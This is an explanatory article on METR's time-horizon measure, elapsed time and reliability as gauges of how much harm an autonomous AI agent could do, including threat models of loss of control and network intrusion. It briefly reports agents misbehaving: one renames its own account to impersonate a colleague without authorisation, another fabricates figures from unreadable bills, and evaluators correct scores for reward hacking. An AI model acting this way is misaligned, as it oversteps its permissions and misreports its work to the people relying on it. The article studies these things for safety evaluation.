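# Human-equivalent task length, elapsed time and reliability as measures of how much harm an AI agent could do

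## What task length, elapsed time and success rate each measure

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The software, called a scaffold or harness, passes the model's output to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a chat account, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step. This loop runs until the model's output indicates that the task is finished, or until it reaches a limit on time or text. Agents write and test programs, look for security holes and fill in forms, often with nobody watching after the first instruction.

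An agent that can do useful work alone might also do harm alone. The worst case is catastrophe, which here means very large or irreversible harm, including the loss of human control over AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* of what a sufficiently capable system might do: develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on its own, or copy itself and adapt outside human control. Either would take many steps, so researchers want to measure how much an agent can do unaided.

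Human-equivalent task length measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person with little prior context needs to complete it. Elapsed time is the clock time an agent takes to finish a task. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, either on one task or averaged over many. People easily confuse task length with elapsed time because both are measured in minutes and hours. They also disagree about which quantity limits the harm an agent could do. Some say it is the length of task the agent can complete, and others say it is the agent's speed. Still others argue that an agent must be highly reliable before it can do great harm, while their opponents reply that one success in a great many attempts would be enough.

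Much of the confusion comes from the 50% time horizon, which the Kwa paper introduced. The paper is by researchers at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The 50% time horizon is the human-equivalent task length at which an agent's predicted chance of success is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

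### How METR arrives at a time horizon

The method begins with 170 tasks assembled by Kwa and colleagues. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person between one second and thirty seconds, 97 are broader software tasks that take between one minute and thirty hours, and the other seven are mostly machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular-dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Inferring from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster. A program scores every result.

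METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The original paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. People completed 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or about half, so a 50% success rate for an agent is not as weak as it may sound.

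Leaving out failed human attempts is a judgement call. Kwa defended it in a later note for METR, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting these attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase makes sense, because if an expert gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that.

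When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. Times of 10, 20 and 40 minutes give 20 minutes, where the ordinary average would give a little over 23. The geometric mean reduces the effect of one very slow person, and Kwa's note estimates that the ordinary average would have made times about 25% longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis from the University of California, Berkeley, puts the typical number of human attempts at only about four per task. For 29% of the tasks in the later, larger set, METR had no usable human times and used a value supplied by an expert instead.

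The agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six under the current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task yields a graded score, METR sets the threshold for success at a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct the scores. The calculation does not include how long the agent took.

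The last step is to fit a curve to these results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. For each agent, METR chooses the h and b that best fit the curve to the recorded successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that no family dominates. In the paper, the curve is a logistic function, p = σ(b(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). With natural logarithms the two forms are identical, because e raised to b(log t − log h) is (t/h)^b. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of b, so h is the 50% horizon.

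The other number, b, is the slope, which determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, p/(1 − p), as (h/t)^b, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^b. The table shows this for two imaginary agents, both with a horizon of two hours.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success if b = 1 | Chance of success if b = 2 |
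|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

Both agents have the same 50% horizon, but the one with the shallow slope fails more than three times as often on half-hour tasks and succeeds more than three times as often on eight-hour tasks. Real agents look more like the shallow case. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts b between roughly 0.8 and 1 in this formula.

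The value of b reflects both how consistent an agent is and how much tasks that take people equally long differ in difficulty for a machine, which can be widely. If an agent always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, its average success rate would still fall gradually as tasks got longer, even though its result on any one task would be predictable. METR reports a pattern close to this for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then put at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on around a third and failed every time on another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the rest. A 50% success rate averaged over tasks therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task. Measuring reliability, in the sense of how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats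 the same task under the same conditions, requires looking separately at the repeated runs.

Nguyen and Fithian give further reason not to read much into one agent's slope. In a 2026 research note for METR, Barry had already found that the curve predicted held-out data better with a single b for all agents. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in their reanalysis on eleven of twelve measures of predictive accuracy. With a single b, the agents' curves differ only in h, so every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon.

 

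The same reanalysis tested the curve's assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. The assumption mostly holds, but difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### One run, measured several ways

The running example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a failed run that shows that these measures differ. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the chat as an administrator, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to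 Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

The elapsed time was 22 minutes. The agent took 98 actions, or one every 13 or 14 seconds. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent, producing the new account name and the misdirected message. Someone who judged the run by its length or activity would be looking mainly at time the agent spent waiting.

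Human-equivalent task length does not depend on the agent's behaviour. To measure it using METR's method, an evaluator would give several professionals the same request and time them. Suppose, with invented figures, that they needed 5, 10 and 20 minutes. The geometric mean is 10, so this would be a ten-minute task even if the agent gave up after two minutes or waited until the next morning. Cost is separate from both task length and elapsed time. Providers commonly charge for the text a model reads and writes, so the waiting turns would add to the bill without advancing the task.

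The run counts as one failure in the success rate. If the agent succeeded in the other seven of eight runs (again an invented figure), its success rate on the task would be 87.5%, and somebody would still have to find and repair the renamed account. A scorer that checks only for a copied repository and a running server would give this run the same zero as a run in which the agent did nothing. It would also give full marks to an agent that renamed the account and then finished the job. Wang and colleagues deal with this by separating task completion from policy-compliant completion, which also requires that the agent be authorized to take every action it takes. In this run, the agent was not authorized to change the user directory.

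The number of operations a task requires can differ from the number an agent performs in a run. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a long run may be a sign of trouble. It may also consist of easy steps. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) although the decisions are simple. Renaming the account did trivial damage, and only in a simulation, but restarting the agent from an earlier saved state would not have undone it. The same would be true of a payment or a published file.

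### Three misreadings of the time horizon

METR says the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Confusing the two is the most common mistake. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go a program that a person would build by trial and error, and they need to look up less. METR gives no standard elapsed times because these vary greatly with the company that runs the model and with the agent's set-up. Kwa's note for METR describes the horizon better, as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

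Elapsed time can fall while success rises. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The running times come from simulations. These figures don't give either model's time horizon, because they don't include how long the tasks take a person.

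An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a professional's full day of work. METR's human times come from people as new to the task as a recent hire or freelance contractor would be, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. Horizons in other fields can be far shorter. Kwa's note puts them at 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision, and at about two minutes for one model's attempts to make coffee in the real world.

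Kwa adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that agents take over. An agent may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes more human labour to fix. These limits matter to employers who want dependable work, but may not apply to attackers, who might tolerate failures that no employer would accept.

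Adding short tasks together does not make a long one. In METR's terms, solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching a text of ten million words for a few hidden facts is not a long task either, because many people, or many copies of a model, could divide the pages among them. METR's long tasks are harder to divide, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A fraud campaign of a million tailored messages may therefore be enormous and still have a short task length, if each message can be written independently of the others.

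### Current horizons and their error ranges

METR's estimates have climbed from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to hours and then days. In early 2026, METR re-estimated several models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

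| Agent's model | 50% time horizon | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

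METR obtains such ranges by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs many times, refits the curve each time and checks how much the estimate changes. The re-estimate of early 2026 raised GPT-5's figure by 55%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new task set and chance variation between runs, and in small part to new testing software. Small differences between two models' figures therefore mean little.

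The ranges widen towards the bottom of the table because there were too few long tasks. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Even the enlarged set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. A strong agent's success curve crosses 50% at lengths where there are few tasks, so a handful of results can move the crossing by many hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

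METR published a replacement on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, writes that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is rounded and second-hand, so it gives an order of magnitude but is too imprecise to compare closely with the table.

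The growth rate of horizons is more certain than any single horizon, because an unusually hard batch of tasks lowers every model's horizon together and changes the trend little. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a range of 166 to 240 days. On the enlarged task set, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remained untested.

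## The view that task length is the limit

Agents' horizons may be doubling every few months. People who treat task length as the limit think that a harmful project which would take a skilled person a month becomes a serious threat once agents can complete month-long tasks. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay critical of the measure, reports that METR has suggested thresholds of tens of hours for automating much of AI research and one month for catastrophic harm. Such figures rest on the idea that the parts of some projects depend on each other so closely that an agent must be able to complete the whole project.

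### Work that cannot be split

Running more copies of a weak model, or running it faster, would help with METR's thousand mathematics problems. A thousand copies could take one problem each and finish them all in the time one problem takes. Neither change would help much with METR's contrasting case, debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand copies that started together would all face the first fault. A faster agent would complete each step sooner, but it would still get stuck if it could not work out why its fifth repair undid its first.

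An intruder in a company's computer network is in a similar position. The intruder learns from each machine they enter which others are within reach and what protects them, so nobody can assign the later steps in advance. The intruder has to remember what has failed, notice when a plan has stopped working and find another.

Some evidence suggests that growing horizons reflect these abilities. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed runs by an agent built on a version of GPT-4 and 32 by an agent built on o1, a later OpenAI model. The GPT-4 agent failed in 12 runs because it repeated actions that had already failed, and the o1 agent did so in only two. The o1 agent gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for the GPT-4 agent. The counts are not directly comparable, because the o1 agent solved more tasks and so failed on harder ones. The fall from 12 to two is still large for a sample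 of this size, and it is relevant because an agent cannot debug if it keeps repeating a failed step.

The success curve gives a rough estimate of how often an agent would complete a project longer than its horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete a task that takes a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, about 7% of the time if the slope b is 1 and 0.5% of the time if b is 2. These figures are only illustrations, because they extrapolate the curve far beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. The curve still implies that the chance of success shrinks gradually beyond the horizon and never reaches zero.

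The case is weakest in assuming that a month-long project is a single task. In his 2026 note for METR, Kwa points out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human tasks that take months require collaboration. No METR task involves a continuing exchange with a person. He therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

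Many long projects also have natural stopping points, where one worker can write down everything the next one needs to know. If somebody can plan the whole project, each worker needs a horizon only as long as the longest stretch between stopping points. A month of harmful work might divide into twenty one-day stages. Task length is a firmer limit where workers learn things along the way that they cannot easily pass on. It is unclear how many dangerous projects are like that.

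### How well length predicts success

In the original study, agents failed much more often on long tasks than on short ones. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models and found that the logarithm of the time humans took accounted for about four-fifths of the variation between tasks (R² of about 0.8). Different models also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, which suggests that a task's difficulty is largely the same for all the models.

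An R² of 0.8 somewhat overstates how well human time predicts success. The tasks run from one second to thirty hours, a factor of about 100,000, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would predict success fairly well over such a range. Any such measure would rate picking a shell script out of four file names as easier than writing custom graphics-chip code. Success rates also jump at around one minute, where the very short tasks end and a separately designed set begins, so part of the relation may come from how researchers built the two sets. Averaging over models hides further variation. Human time predicts success much less well for a single agent and a narrow range of lengths, as GPT-5's mixed results near its own horizon showed.

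On other sets of tasks, the relation between task length and success can disappear. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs that clients paid for. The price of a job should roughly follow the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa writes in his note for METR that he still does not know why. Length may also be a poor measure of difficulty for questions about videos. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that models could answer more than half of the questions about videos of around an hour. A person needs an hour to watch such a video, but the question may be easy.

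Kwa and colleagues trust the long-run trend more than any single horizon, because errors from the choice of tasks largely cancel out of the trend. Kwa's later note adds that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, the date at which agents reach a given task length would move by less than two years at the original rate of one doubling every 207 days. When Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend, it reached a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

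This is reassuring for forecasters, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular agent could complete a particular project today. With a tenfold error, they couldn't tell whether the agent can do two days' work or a month's.

The trend itself is uncertain. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, probably because the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data, and all four matched it equally well, but their forecasts diverge. Under steady exponential growth, the 95% range for reaching an extreme horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033. Under one accelerating curve, it is July 2028 to March 2032.

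### What a tenfold gain means

Equal steps on a chart of horizons represent equal progress only if each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that this does not hold for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. They analysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks using item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together, based on which pupils answer which questions correctly.

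In their fullest model, each AI has an ability α and each task a difficulty θ, and the chance of success p follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where β is the same for every AI. Human time comes in through a second relation. The expected difficulty of a task that takes a person time t is f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible curve that can level off but never fall. Individual tasks, and whole families of tasks, can be harder or easier than the curve predicts. METR's method in effect assumes that f is a straight line.

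An AI's 50% horizon is the human time at which f equals α/β, so finding it means inverting f to go from difficulty to time. A small gain in ability lengthens the horizon much more where f is flat than where it is steep.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each doubling of human time adds a quarter of a unit of difficulty in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes and one unit everywhere else. Raising an AI's horizon tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings, would then take about 0.8 units of ability from 3 to 30 minutes but 3.3 units from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In the real data, an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon had similar chances of success at every length that Nguyen and Fithian checked, from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

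The correction mainly affects older models. Much of the improvement in fit came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fall outside METR's original 95% ranges. For the strongest AIs, the straight and flexible curves nearly coincide. But no task in the set takes more than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between task length and difficulty should stay straight beyond that. If month-long tasks were hardly more difficult than week-long ones, a small improvement could extend agents' horizons from a week to a month. If difficulty rose steeply with length, horizons would grow more slowly even if ability kept improving at the same pace.

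They also rescaled their ability estimates to fit the axis of METR's chart. The result matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, and was visibly closer to them than the horizons from their own model were. METR may therefore have been tracking ability at software tasks more accurately than task length in human hours. This matters little for following progress, but it matters more for comparing an agent with a month-long project, which depends on the hours being right.

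Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. If he is right, a straight line on METR's chart cannot establish that capability itself is growing exponentially. The argument about harmful projects requires only that longer tasks be harder, so the difficulty added by each doubling in length can vary.

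### Errors in the human times

Timing people is a noisy way to measure a task's length. Barry, in his research note for METR, compared successful attempts at the same tasks and estimated that 80% of single human times are within about a factor of three of the true length. For lengths that researchers or experts had estimated, the factor was four. Combining four independent successes halves the error on a logarithmic scale, so a factor of three becomes its square root, about 1.7. But long tasks rarely have that many successes, and often have none. This is one reason Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

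Random errors in recorded task times can also bias the horizons of the strongest models. If many tasks truly take eight hours, most of the tasks that METR lists at 16 hours will have recorded times that are too long, and an agent that solves them will get too much credit. Barry's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although he could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 correction for failed human attempts raises them. The two corrections would roughly cancel if both were right, so they give little reason to think that the published horizons are far too high or far too low.

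METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation, the confidence intervals for horizons widened by only 14%. An error that affects all the times in the same direction would matter more. If they were all off by a factor of 2.3, a shift ErnestScribbler considered, a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or 28 hours, though the doubling time would hardly change.

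This is because the success curve depends only on t/h, the ratio of the task's length to the agent's horizon. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every agent's horizon doubles, and the number of doublings between an old model and a new one stays the same. Only the dates at which agents reach a given horizon change. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift those dates by about five months at the more recent rate of one doubling every 131 days.

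An error that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, which would cause such an error by making those tasks look too short. Suppose the recorded times were right for one-minute tasks but only half the true figure for 16-hour tasks. There are about ten doublings between one minute and 16 hours, but METR's recorded times would span only nine. The true doubling time would then be about 10% shorter than the measured one.

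Whose time is measured can matter more than any of this. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Similarly, if a specialist says that an attack would take a week, an agent's horizon should be compared with the time a skilled newcomer would need, which could be months.

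### Whether longer tasks are harder for a machine

Measuring human completion times more accurately would not show whether they rank tasks correctly by difficulty for a machine. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that it makes little sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war are difficult in different ways, and the essay expresses doubt that hours can serve as a common unit for them.

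One commenter replies that the trend in horizons is an observed regularity that needs no theory of difficulty. The commenter compares it to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as developers make it larger and train it on more data. This is a fair defence of forecasts, but it gives less support to the conclusion that an agent with a 12-hour horizon could not complete a particular month-long project, because that conclusion depends on where a single task belongs on the scale.

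Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised a similar objection with David Rein, a co-author of the original paper, in the episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Multiplying 67 by 34 on paper takes most people a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for people who know how, but far fewer people do. METR counts only successful attempts, so it would give both tasks the same length.

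Rein agrees that the measure leaves out expertise, and says this is deliberate. Many benchmarks rank questions by how few people can answer them, and models do very well on those. When he spoke, in September 2025, models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but often failed at everyday jobs not much harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to measure whatever the models lacked. Timing people who already have the relevant knowledge should give a measure closer to the number of actions a task requires, which Rein tentatively connects with agency. Researchers could try to count the actions directly, but he expects that to be harder.

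Rein's defence fits the argument about indivisible work well. If agents have plenty of knowledge but struggle to carry out a long series of actions, a measure that leaves out knowledge is the right one to track. The defence fits less well when a project depends on one piece of expertise. One of METR's hardest tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for turning data into a short code. Rein said on AXRP that this task is hard more because of the expertise it requires than the number of steps. An agent might finish it quickly by adapting the published attacks, but if it can't adapt them, it might never finish, however well it handles long tasks.

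Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as novelty and a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks even when the tasks took humans the same time. Rein does not claim that METR has tried every alternative, and he would like to explain more of the variation in agents' success with measures like this. But people disagree about what counts as messy. One of his colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because the instructions state what to do and a program checks the result.

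## The view that speed in elapsed time matters more

People who put speed first argue that danger depends on how much an agent gets done before anyone can react. Human-equivalent task length leaves out the agent's own speed by design, so of two agents with the same time horizon, one can be much harder to stop than the other. If one takes a month to get through a company's network and the other takes an afternoon, the company has weeks to notice the slower one.

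### How much faster agents are

METR's "several times faster" is a rough figure. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gives measured ratios for office work such as analysing data and designing web pages. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about eight and a half times as fast, and 96.4% fewer actions. If both averages apply to a typical task, each agent action took about three times as long as a human one, so the agents were faster because they took fewer actions. The people often worked click by click in programs such as Excel, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even graphic design. One short script can replace hundreds of clicks. According to METR, agents also need to look up less, and many write code much faster than human engineers do.

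The ratio probably overstates the agents' advantage. Their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's, so the tasks that both completed are disproportionately ones that suit a machine. Some failures also looked like finished work. One agent that could not read a set of scanned bills made up plausible numbers and delivered them in a spreadsheet.

An agent's speed depends on the whole system as well as the model. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 tasks. OpenClaw typically took about three times as long, though each system fully completed 26% of the tasks. The rate at which the model generates text also matters. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, separates the time a model spends generating text from the time the computer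 takes to respond. It then recalculates each agent's time as if every model wrote 100 tokens a second. Writing 30,000 tokens takes five minutes at that rate, but 30 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second. Faster chips could therefore suddenly make an agent quicker without increasing its human-equivalent task length.

METR's *exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) measures the human time that agents save. It covers 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The time saved can be far greater than the speed of any one agent would suggest, because a person can start five agents and go to lunch while they work.

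### Output per hour

Suppose a task takes a skilled person two hours, and an agent attempts it in ten minutes and succeeds half the time. In an hour, the agent makes six attempts and completes three tasks, while the person completes half a task. In general, an agent that works s times as fast as a person and succeeds with probability p produces ps times as much as a person who always succeeds. Here s is 12 and p is one half, so the agent produces six times as much. It would match the person's output even if it succeeded only one time in twelve.

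Speed can also make up for a low success rate on tasks beyond the agent's horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope b of 1 succeeds on 20% of eight-hour tasks. If it were still twelve times as fast as a person on those tasks, it would produce 2.4 times the person's output. With a slope of 2, it would succeed on only 6% of eight-hour tasks and produce about 0.7 times the person's output.

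If nobody reacts for a day, the agent in the example completes 72 two-hour tasks, compared with four for a person who works eight hours. Running more copies multiplies the total, and copies can be cheap. In *Buildrix* (2026), a test of eight building-engineering tasks, the average run cost $0.58, and agents scored an average of 78, compared with 84 for the engineers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. By mid-August 2026, the company counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

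The figure of three successes an hour assumes that each attempt is either a new task or an independent chance at an old one. This is a safe assumption when the agent has a long queue of separate tasks, because it would still complete three an hour even if it always solved half of them and never solved the rest. On a single task, the same agent would either succeed within the first ten minutes or never succeed, so being able to retry quickly would not help.

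The figure also assumes that a failure takes no longer than a success. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on biological image analysis, runs that scored close to zero took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that earned at least half marks. If failures took twice as long as successes in the example, the average attempt would last 15 minutes and the agent would complete two tasks an hour.

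Somebody also has to tell the successes from the failures. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, includes this step in its estimates of time saved, in which an expert reviews the model's output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and finally does the job by hand. Suppose that each review takes 20 minutes and the expert gives the agent only one try. The agent's ten-minute attempt and the review take half an hour, and in half of cases the expert then spends two hours on the task, so the average is 90 minutes. The agent works twelve times as fast as the expert, but using it reduces the average time by only a quarter. An attacker would avoid most of the review time where success is obvious, as when a stolen password either opens an account or does not.

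### Waiting that speed cannot shorten

Most projects include some waiting for things that a faster agent cannot hurry, such as a delivery, a reply or a long test. If a project contains W hours of human work, the agent works s times as fast as a person, and outside waiting takes E hours that cannot overlap with the work, then

elapsed time = W/s + E

If a project involves 40 hours of work and 24 hours of waiting, doing the work ten times faster brings the total to 4 + 24 = 28 hours. Doing it a hundred times faster brings the total to 24.4 hours, so the second tenfold increase saves only 3.6 hours.

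The same formula gives the largest project that an agent can finish before defenders stop it. If they step in R hours after the start, the project must satisfy W ≤ s(R − E). Suppose the project involves 24 hours of waiting and defenders need 30 hours to step in. An agent that works ten times as fast as a human then has time for 60 hours of human work, provided it is capable of that work. If the defenders need only 24 hours, the agent cannot finish in time at any speed. The case for speed is therefore strongest for harm that an agent can do entirely inside computers, with little waiting.

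An AI agent can spend most of its time waiting, even in programming. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. The model's thinking and writing took 227 minutes, or 26% of the time. About two thirds of the night went on running tests and checking the app on a simulated phone. An infinitely fast model would still have needed about 11 hours. This is one developer's log, and about 10% of the time may be in the wrong category, but waiting would still account for most of the night.

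Blahunka then had the agents build two features at once, each with its own simulated phone, and made some smaller changes. The next run produced twice as many features. Waiting had delayed each feature much more than it had limited the number ready by morning. An attacker with many targets could likewise work on one while waiting on another, which would be impossible with only one target.

Much of the waiting in research is for people to check results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The model found the attack in a week. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A model ten times as fast would have saved about six days out of roughly five weeks. OpenAI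 likewise expects its overall research progress to lag behind its gains in coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

### Half an hour against sixty hours

Two of Anthropic's results in cryptography had very different running times. The quicker one concerned ECDSA, a widely used method of signing digital messages. Its standard curves depend on numbers called seeds, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation was that an NSA employee had generated them from a joke sentence. An Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude where the seeds came from, without mentioning this theory. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the model solved the problem in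 under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator that took its starting value from the clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the answer with his own program, three years after announcing a reward for it.

The slower result was an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. It took Claude Mythos Preview about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, and a person gave occasional guidance, mostly on managing the project. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack.

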